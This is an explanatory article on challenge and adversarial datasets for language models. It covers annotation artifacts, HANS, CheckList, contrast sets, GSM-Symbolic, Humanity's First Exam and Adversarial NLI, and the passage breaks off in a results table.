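# Adversarial and challenge datasets: finding and repairing weaknesses in language models

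## What challenge datasets are and why ordinary tests miss weaknesses

A challenge dataset is a collection of test examples that people can answer but that a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to process or produce language) is likely to get wrong. Researchers build them because ordinary tests miss many weaknesses. A model can match people on a standard test and then fail after someone adds one sentence to a test passage or changes a single character. Developers study the failures to learn what a model cannot do. They often then fine-tune the model (train it further) on a small set of similar examples to try to remove the weakness.

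### Two tasks and their scores

Most of the controlled experiments in this field use one of two tasks. One is natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it (entailment). "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true alongside it (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave these sentences as examples to about 2,500 paid online workers. The workers saw photo captions without the photos and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. The resulting dataset, SNLI, contains about 570,000 pairs.

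In extractive question answering, the model receives a passage and a question and marks the stretch of the passage that answers it. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a large dataset of this kind built from Wikipedia paragraphs. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as water that falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

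Such answers usually get two scores, exact match and F1, which both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). For example, if the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough", P is 1 and R is 2/4, so F1 is 0.67 and exact match is zero. If a question has several references, the best match counts, and the final score is the average over all questions. People answering SQuAD questions scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of their mismatches were harmless differences like the one above.

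### What a test from the same source can and cannot detect

Both datasets are divided into three parts: a training set that the model learns from, a development set for adjusting the model, and a test set for scoring it on examples it has not seen. Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their 536 Wikipedia articles to training and 10% each to development and testing. Bowman and colleagues kept 550,152 pairs for training and 10,000 each for development and testing, and let no caption appear in more than one part.

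Splitting a dataset into training and test sets exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on patterns found throughout the dataset. Those patterns appear in both sets because the same pool of writers, following the same instructions, wrote all the examples.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used a toy experiment to show how an ordinary test can miss a weakness. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but that test couldn't show which rule it had learned. At least three rules would have produced the same score: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels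 (the moons were smaller), or by position. When the researchers moved the stars and moons around, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had learned position.

Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on data like the training data but fails on other data. In one of their examples, a classifier recognises cows on grass but misses a cow on a beach. Detecting a shortcut requires an out-of-distribution test, whose examples come from a different source or process than the training data.

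### An artifact in the data, with numbers

In 2018, two papers reported that programs could use a shortcut in natural language inference (NLI). The task is to judge the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, so a program that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the most common label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues) tested this with fastText, a simple classifier that works from single words and pairs of adjacent words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues) used a neural network adapted from a system called InferSent and ran it on ten datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent on four of them.

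| Dataset | Always the commonest label | fastText, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI (same task, more kinds of text) | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| SPR (pairs built from templates) | 65.4 | not run | 86.6 |
| SICK (rule-made pairs, labelled by people) | 56.9 | not run | 56.9 |

The neural network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On SPR, it even beat the best published result for a model that reads both sentences, which was 80.6%. The SICK row shows that the leak comes from how a particular dataset was made and is not inherent to the task.

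An annotation artifact is an accidental pattern in a dataset that lets a model guess the label without doing the task. The artifacts in SNLI arose because workers wrote hypotheses in a hurry. The quickest way to contradict a caption is to negate it, so "nobody", "no" and "never" point to contradiction. A neutral hypothesis needs something the caption leaves open, and workers often added a purpose ("to catch a stick"). For entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or just deleted words. Length also helps a model guess the label, since about half of all hypotheses of twelve words or more are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Gururangan and colleagues noticed that the example in the workers' instructions shows several of these patterns, and suspect that it primed the workers to use them.

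One can measure how far a word gives the label away by dividing the number of hypotheses that have both the word and the label by the number that have the word at all:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing the phrase "nobody is" in its NLI data was a contradiction. Few words are both common and this predictive of a label, so a classifier has to combine many weak clues.

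The existence of a shortcut does not prove that a full model uses it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into the examples fastText had got right ("easy") and those it had got wrong ("hard"), then ran three of the strongest NLI models of the day, all of which read both sentences. These models scored 84.7% to 86.5% on the whole set, over 92% on the easy part and 69.4% to 72.7% on the hard part. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that they relied on the artifacts, since examples without give-away words may be harder for other reasons. The models still scored about twice the rate of guessing on the hard part, so they had also learned something about the task.

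Examples written by language models also contain artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4. Some dataset builders now test their own data this way. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

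Multiple-choice tests, a standard format for today's models, have a similar problem, because a model can pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test with pictures and ten options per question, when both the picture and the question were hidden.

When a model can answer a multiple-choice item without seeing the question, that is now weaker evidence that the test is flawed. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that models which reason before answering sometimes work out the missing question from the options. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, the question is probably about recycling, and a model that infers this has done much of the intended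 work. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, therefore asked models to guess the question too, and counted a shortcut only when the answer was right and the guessed question was wrong. This reduced the share of suspect items on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of commonsense knowledge, from 83% to 6%. The result depends on an AI judge that agreed with human annotators about four times in five, but the drop is large enough to allow for many errors by the judge. The criticism of SNLI still holds, because a classifier that works from words and word pairs cannot reconstruct a missing premise.

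### Where hard examples come from

Researchers obtain challenge examples in four main ways. The first is to write tests for a suspected weakness. For instance, if models treat negation as a sign of contradiction, researchers can add "and false is not true" to a hypothesis, which does not change the meaning for a human reader. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, analysed a set of NLI tests made this way. The second is to ask people to fool a live model and have other people check the results. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, built a public web platform for this. The third is to generate or alter examples with a program, as in Adversarial SQuAD, a 2017 dataset that adds misleading sentences to SQuAD passages. The fourth is to filter a large pool of existing examples, keeping those that a chosen model gets wrong. The "hard" part of SNLI was made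 this way.

Real projects mix tests written for a suspected weakness with adversarial examples, which someone wrote, altered or selected because a model gets them wrong. To interpret the results, readers need to know whether a model had to fail an example for it to be included. A model can pass a test written for a suspected weakness, which shows that the suspicion was wrong. Adversarial examples can't show this for the model they were chosen against, because its low score results from the selection. They are more informative about other models and later ones.

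Filtering a dataset to remove artifacts can create new ones. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every SNLI contradiction containing the word "no" would create a new artifact, because the word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses.

Developers can use challenge examples to measure a model or to retrain it, but a correct answer to an example proves little once the model has been trained on it. Dataset creators therefore often split challenge datasets into training and test parts, like ordinary datasets, or keep most of a test private.

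### From "Build It Break It" to the chatbots of 2026

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes an early organised attempt to find weaknesses on purpose, a 2017 competition called "Build It Break It, The Language Edition". The organisers objected to testing systems only on data that look like the training data, because a system can then ignore anything rare, such as negation, and still score almost as well. "Builders" supplied systems that judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. "Breakers" looked at the systems' output on sample data, then took real review sentences and changed each one slightly to make pairs such as "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!" A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong, and the small difference between the sentences then helped identify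 the cause of the error.

Four breaker teams tested six systems, and each system broke on between 24% and 29% of the pairs. A system that got both sentences in a pair wrong did not count as broken, so these percentages are not error rates. One pair broke all six systems. It changed "a little too willing to swoon in its own weird embrace" to "just willing enough", which made a negative comment about a film positive. The system with the lowest average F1 (here a score for the positive and negative labels) was broken less often than one that ranked above it. The organisers also found some of the breakers' labels questionable and concluded that outsiders should check the labels in a future round.

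In the years that followed, models scored higher and researchers built harder tests. A model passed the human F1 of 91.22 on SQuAD 1.1 in September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote examples against a live model over three rounds, and in 2021 Dynabench extended the idea to several tasks. By 2026 the models being tested were general chatbots, many of which could also read images. On the visual test in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on 544 simple prompts in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, while individual people averaged 90.8% on the prompts they were given. The remaining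 weakness of these five was mostly inconsistency, and their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. Across all 18 models tested, about three-quarters of wrong answers were errors of visual perception.

### The order of work

A full project has five steps: build, check, diagnose, retrain and retest. Building means obtaining the examples in one or more of the ways above. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, wrote prompts that each target a single skill, and kept only those that at least one model from a fixed panel failed at least once in four tries.

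Checking whether the failures are the model's fault can eliminate more than half of the prompts. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 groups of prompts. They dropped 64 because fewer than three of four people could solve the original prompt, and another 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar defects, which left 136.

The next step is to diagnose the cause, since a real failure can have more than one. Liu and colleagues distinguish a weakness of the dataset, where the training data lacked such examples, from a weakness of the model, which cannot learn the skill even when trained on some. Fine-tuning the model on a few challenge examples helps to tell which it is.

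In retraining, developers use the same technique to repair the model, fine-tuning it on its failures. They then retest it on challenge examples it has not seen, on the original test to check whether its performance there has dropped, and on data from other sources. This last check is easy to skip but important, because a challenge dataset also comes from one source and has its own patterns, and a model can learn a shortcut from them as it did from SNLI.

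## Writing tests for a suspected weakness

Researchers who suspect that a model relies on a particular shortcut can write a test for it. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the shortcut as a rule that predicts the model's answer to any given example.
2. Write examples on which the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers.
3. Balance the labels by adding a similar number of examples on which they give the same answer.
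4. Add controls that rule out other reasons for failure, such as rare words or absurd sentences.
5. Compare the model's scores on the two halves.

A model that uses the shortcut will score high on the half where the shortcut gives the right answer and low on the half where it gives the wrong one. A model that merely finds the sentences confusing will do badly on both halves. The balancing matters because if every correct answer were "does not follow", a model that always gave this answer would get a perfect score without understanding anything.

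### Word overlap in natural language inference

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used this procedure to build HANS, a test for natural language inference (NLI). They suspected that NLI models answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, and they defined three shortcuts of this kind that models might use.

| Shortcut | Assumes that a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
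|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis that uses only its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

They had good reason for the suspicion. MultiNLI, their models' training dataset, contains 2,158 pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise and follows from it, but only 261 in which such a hypothesis does not follow. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model could learn to answer "contradiction" in such cases and keep the shortcut for everything else.

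The sentence pairs in HANS come from templates. One template for the subsequence shortcut has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", which gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each of the three shortcuts gives the wrong answer on five templates, including this one, and the right answer on five others, such as the one that pairs "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" with "Tourists helped the lawyer". Each template produces 1,000 pairs, so HANS has 30,000, and the correct answer is "entailment" for exactly half of them.

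HANS also uses a vocabulary in which any noun can plausibly go with any verb, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd, like "The book read the student". Some pairs depend on knowing that a verb such as "believed" can introduce a whole clause, so the researchers used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each construction they needed. They also tested people on the task. Three linguists averaged 97%, while online workers averaged 76%. The workers did about equally well when the answer was "entailment" (75%) and when it was not (77%), so the shortcuts do not explain their errors.

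The main results are for BERT, a Google language model that was among the strongest of its time. It scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, its accuracy in percent was:

| Shortcut | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

The average of these six scores is 55%, which looks like guessing. Only the separate scores show that BERT was following a rule close to the one the researchers had written down. BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, changing "The senators mentioned the artist" to "The artist mentioned the senators". But it scored about 50% on clauses that follow words like "if" and "unless", so it had learned some exceptions to the rule. It could learn many more, since it did very well on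 HANS after McCoy and colleagues added similar examples to its training data.

### A grid of tests for commercial systems

HANS covers one family of shortcuts in one task. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a more general method called CheckList, which they adapted from software testing. A tester fills in a grid. The rows are capabilities that a task may need, such as vocabulary, negation, handling of names, order of events, robustness to typing errors, and knowing who did what to whom. The columns are three types of test:

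- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. For a system that judges whether a text is positive or negative, "The food is not poor" must not come out as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, if at all. Adding "You are lame." to a message should not make its score more positive.

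Invariance and directional tests only compare a model's outputs before and after a change to the input. They need no reference answers, so testers can run them on any text they have. For minimum functionality tests, CheckList provides templates such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" and generates every combination of fillers. A language model suggests words for the gaps, and the tester sorts them.

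Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to the sentiment systems that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and got similar results when they repeated the tests in April 2020. The table shows each system's failure rate on some of the tests.

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative word | The food is not poor. | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 |
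| Negation at the end | I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Opinion that changed | I used to hate this airline, although now I like it. | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 |
| Place name replaced | Cuba, Canada | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Random link or user name added | @pi9QDK | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 |
| Negative phrase added | You are lame. | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |

These rates do not measure how often the systems failed in ordinary use. The researchers chose to publish tests with high failure rates, and real sentences usually contain more clues than template sentences do. For example, a version of BERT trained on film reviews was right on 91.5% of real review sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed 84.8% of the tests with a negation at the end. This is probably because most real sentences with a negation can be judged from their other words. The model may still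 misjudge a customer's sentence when its sentiment depends on the negation.

The researchers also checked whether CheckList helps people other than its inventors. They spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment system. The team had already tested the system on public datasets and on its own collections, including one for negation, and had been fixing bugs that customers reported. In the session, the team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about.

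In a more controlled study, 18 people with some experience in language processing spent two hours testing a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Those who got no help wrote an average of 5.8 tests each and found 2.2 bugs that they rated serious enough to fix. Those who got short descriptions of the capabilities to test wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 such bugs, and those who also got templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2. Most of the improvement came from the descriptions. The templates mainly increased the average size of a test, from 5 examples to 198. Each group had only six people, and they rated their own bugs, though a new rater later gave nearly identical totals.

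### Small edits that change the answer

Template sentences are simple and often odd, and a model may fail on them partly because they are unlike anything in its training data. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by editing real test examples. A contrast set is a group of small edits to one test example, most of which change the correct answer. In one set, the original sentence correctly describes one of two pictures as showing two chow dogs of similar colour and pose facing each other. Changing the dogs in the sentence to cats, or their number to three, makes it false.

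Formally, if x is the original example, a contrast set C(x) is a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where y′ is the correct answer to the edited example x′, d measures how far apart two examples are, and ε is a small number. In practice no good formula for d exists for language, so the researchers let experts judge what counts as a small edit. The idea works against shortcuts because a small edit leaves most of the accidental clues in place. If a model got the original right from those clues alone, it will give the same answer again, and this time it will be wrong.

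The main score for contrast sets is consistency, the percentage of sets in which the model gets the original and every edit right. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model on each. On all ten, the model scored lower on the edited examples than on the original test. The largest fall was on DROP, a reading test that needs arithmetic, where F1 dropped from 79.9 to 54.2. The edited examples were not much harder for people. On four datasets, researchers who had not written the edits scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on them than on the originals.

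Consistency is always lower than accuracy because a model has to get every example in a set right. To see whether consistency adds information beyond accuracy, one can compare it with the value expected if errors were independent. When each set has one original and one edit, that value is the product of the accuracies on the originals and the edits. The table makes this comparison for four such datasets, in percent. The products are approximate because they use the score on the original test in place of the score on the originals in the contrast sets.

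| Task | Original | Edited | Both right, if errors are independent | Both right, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 79.0 | 77.8 |
| Does an argument support a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Applying a described cause to a new situation (ROPES) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 29.8 | 17.3 |

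On the first three tasks, the consistency score is about what the two accuracies predict, so it adds little information. On the last task, though, it does add some. A grammar parser has to decide, for example, that "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser got both sentences of a pair right much less often than it would have if its errors were independent. Gardner and colleagues attribute this to the parser choosing between "demanded" and "talks" by a fixed preference and mostly ignoring the words after "with". Such a parser gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so its accuracy is near 50% and looks the same as guessing.

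Contrast sets are fairly quick to write. For most of the datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits would take roughly a working week, although the grammar examples took about 15 minutes each. The researchers recommend that the people who built a dataset also write its contrast sets, because they know best what it should measure. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the edits would then drift towards that model's quirks.

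### School mathematics with changed names and numbers

Researchers can also make templates from real test questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used this method to examine whether chatbots solve school mathematics problems or partly remember them. The questions came from GSM8K, a popular set of over 8,000 problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The researchers replaced names and numbers in 100 test questions with variables, and added conditions to keep the problems sensible (for instance, that a division comes out whole). They then generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 parallel tests of 100 questions. Every version of a question needs the same reasoning, so a model that really solves the problems should do about equally well on all 50 tests.

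They tested 25 models. Scores varied across the 50 tests by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the model's range, which could mean that the originals had leaked into the training data. Adding a clause that looks relevant but has no effect on the answer lowered scores by up to 65%. The researchers suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. But even in 2024, the drop from original to changed questions was negligible for GPT-4o, the strongest general chatbot among the models they discuss.

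The variation between tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right. Its score on 100 questions then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. (The gap is smaller if some questions are always easy and others always hard.) So a spread of 12 to 15 points shows that a model gets some versions of a question right and others wrong, as any model with an ordinary error rate would. The same noise affects the score on the originals, because there are only 100 of them. The 21 models' results are also not independent, because all the models answered the same questions. If the originals happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would show a drop.

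*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the experiment with significance tests and found a significant drop for 40% of the models. Correcting for the number of tests can change whether a drop counts as significant. Gemma-2-9B fell from 69.0% on the original questions to 61.1% on the variants, and a drop that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.024). After correction, the p-value was 0.43. The paper also tested for an effect of larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder whether or not a model has memorised the question. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to prevent this by keeping their numbers close to the original ranges.

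The finding about irrelevant clauses has held up better, and a later experiment added the control it needed. An extra clause makes a problem longer and often adds another number, and either could confuse the model. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared misleading clauses with harmless filler. Filler without digits made no measurable difference, so length is not the cause. When the models reasoned step by step, filler with a number in it lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, and misleading clauses lowered it by about ten. The stray number therefore accounts for roughly half of the drop, and the rest comes from the clause seeming relevant. The full drop is far smaller than the worst case from 2024, although the models and clauses were different.

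*GSM-SEM* (2026) tested several models from 2025 on rewritten GSM8K problems, selected with increasingly strict filters. With no filter, Grok 3's score fell by 1.1%, which is within chance, and GPT-4.1's fell by 2.8%. With the strictest filter, their scores fell by 14.0% and 12.2%. The filter made more difference than the choice of model, so a single figure for the drop means little unless the reader knows how the test builders selected the problems. Small models remain more fragile. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B all do worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K.

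The problem also occurs outside mathematics. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), changing the surface form of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, lowered six models' scores by 7.0 points on average and by 19.8 points in law.

### Easy questions that a model must get right every time

Humanity's First Exam, from November 2026, combines several of these ideas and applies them to the newest models. Kelly and colleagues started with elementary chatbot mistakes that people had shared on social media. From these and other sources they put together 500 trial prompts and sorted them into 23 skills, such as counting objects, reading text in a picture and obeying a strict instruction about format. The list of skills plays the same role as the rows of CheckList's grid.

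The researchers then wrote new prompts, so that models could not have seen them in training. Each prompt had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and simple enough that a failure would look absurd. At least one model in the panel of five, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also had to fail it. This produced 321 seed prompts. For each seed, the researchers tried to write four variants of similar difficulty that at least one model in a panel of seven failed. They dropped six seeds for which they could not do this, leaving 315 families, each made up of a seed and its variants. Later checks reduced these to 136, and the researchers trimmed each family to one seed and three variants, leaving 544 prompts. In one family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture, and a variant asks for the colours of all the vowels.

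This selection mainly distorts the scores of the panel models, and 16 of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts.

The benchmark's strict score is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right on four tries each, which makes sixteen correct answers. The researchers did not run sixteen tries and check them. They ran each prompt six times, counted the correct answers c, and calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be correct:

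C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is 1 if all six answers are correct, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. They multiplied the results for the four prompts in a family and averaged over the 136 families. The score is harsh: a model that gives 23 correct answers out of 24 in a family gets one third of a point for it.

The top five models fall from about 97% on a single try to 85.8% on this score, which requires sixteen correct answers. The fall would be much bigger if errors were random. If every answer had the same independent chance p of being right, the score would be p to the power of 16. The table below compares this with the observed score and with an intermediate case, which uses each model's actual rate of answering one prompt correctly four times in a row and assumes independence only between the four prompts of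 a family. Kelly and colleagues used that intermediate calculation as their baseline. All figures are percentages.

| Model | One try | All sixteen right, if all errors are independent | All sixteen right, if only the four prompts are independent | All sixteen right, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 70 | 90 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 65 | 84 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 59 | 84 | 85.8 |
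| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 59 | 81 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 49 | 77 | 80.5 |
| Average | 96.9 | 60 | 83 | 85.8 |

The observed average is 26 points higher than fully independent errors would give, so the errors cluster. Only about 2.5 of those points come from clustering between the variants in a family. The rest come from clustering within single prompts, since a model that fails a prompt once tends to fail it again. This is clearest in GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 97.8% on one try and 97.9% when any one of four tries is enough. Almost all of its errors come from the roughly 2% of prompts that it gets wrong every time, so rephrasing a question would often help, but repeating it would not. Weaker models are less predictable, and across all 18 models about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model sometimes gets right.

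This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that each family tests one skill. A model that lacked the skill should fail most of the prompts in the family, but usually it fails only one, and often many models fail the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together the models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 to that variant, but only 11 wrong answers to the other three prompts combined. Either the variant contains an unintended difficulty, or it exposes a gap much narrower than "spatial reasoning". The researchers had reviewed the variant and found it unambiguous, but they had only tested people on the seed prompts, so there is no human score for it.

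For the same reason, no one knows how people would do on the strict score. Individuals got 90.8% of the final seeds right. If their errors were independent, they would get sixteen in a row right about 21% of the time, but people's errors probably cluster too.

The benchmark is more useful for locating weaknesses by skill. When Gemini 4 Carbon did more reasoning before answering, its strict score on mathematical and rule-following prompts rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, while its score on vision prompts hardly changed (66.8% to 69.9%). More reasoning fixes slips in a procedure but does not help a model that has misread the picture. The benchmark also includes some altered versions of famous puzzles, which test for the same kind of memorisation as GSM-Symbolic. In about 8% of wrong answers, or under 1% of all answers, the model had answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise.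 These mistakes persist in the models of late 2026 but are now fairly rare, even on prompts chosen to be troublesome.

### What the author did not think to test

All of these tests find only the weaknesses their designers thought to look for. With good controls, a low score can show that a model lacks an ability, but a high score shows only that the model does not have the particular fault being tested. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets, like ordinary test sets, have only "negative predictive power". Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about fairness. The commercial systems passed their simple checks for prejudice, such as rating "I am a black woman" as neutral, and the researchers concluded only that the systems were not unfair enough to fail such tests.

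The CheckList experiments give some idea of how much one person writing tests misses. Participants without a list of capabilities tested about three each, and none of them tested negation or the order of events. Having a list helped a lot, but the researchers' list has gaps too. In its five-hour session, the Microsoft team came up with tests that CheckList's inventors had not considered, such as opinions inside hashtags ("#IHateYou") and negation without a negative word ("I wish it was good").

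Intuition about what is difficult is also a poor guide to what models get wrong. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models across 19 skills and found that the skills that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and had little trouble counting objects, which was among the models' weakest skills. A test writer who chooses questions by imagining what would be hard for a person will therefore often choose ones that are easy for models.

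Starting from failures that other people had posted online, as Kelly and colleagues did, draws on more than one person's imagination. But people post mistakes they notice and find funny or shocking, and the researchers then required each prompt to have "shock value". Such a collection would miss dull, plausible mistakes that nobody spots.

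## Having people write examples that a live model gets wrong

People who write test examples without seeing a model's answers have to guess where it is weak. If they can see its answer to each example as they write, they can find weaknesses by trial and error. Researchers call this set-up a model in the loop.

*Adversarial NLI*, the 2019 dataset usually shortened to ANLI, used a version of the procedure that later projects adapted. One round goes like this:

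1. A paid online worker sees a short passage, which serves as the premise, and a target label such as "definitely incorrect" (contradiction).
2. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
3. The model answers at once, and the worker sees the probability it gave to each label.
4. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. If it is wrong, the worker explains why it may have failed.
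5. Two other people check the label of each apparent failure, and a third breaks ties. The worker earns a bonus if they confirm it.
6. The researchers set aside some confirmed failures for testing and train a new model on the other examples plus older data.
7. The next round starts with the new model and new passages.

In one example, the passage contrasted melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. A worker whose task was to contradict the passage wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model predicted "entailment". One checker chose "neutral", but the other two agreed with the worker, so the example counted as a model error.

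### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In the first round, workers tried to write examples that BERT would get wrong. In the next two rounds, the model was RoBERTa, a stronger successor. The researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
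|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | also round 1 and FEVER (fact-checking) | also round 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Model disagreed with writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Fooling rate (checkers confirmed the failure) | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
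| Median time per confirmed failure | 125 s | 189 s | 157 s |

In rounds 2 and 3, checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent failures. Some of the rest were still good examples, but a project that skipped this check would have overstated the model's error rate by a factor of two.

The fooling rate fell after round 1, but the researchers also switched to a stronger type of model, so the fall does not show how much retraining helped. Rounds 2 and 3 are easier to compare. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9%, and the overall rate rose slightly only because round 3 added other kinds of text.

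The next table gives accuracy on the test sets, where guessing scores 33%.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (opponent in round 1) | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
| RoBERTa (opponent in round 2) | also FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 |
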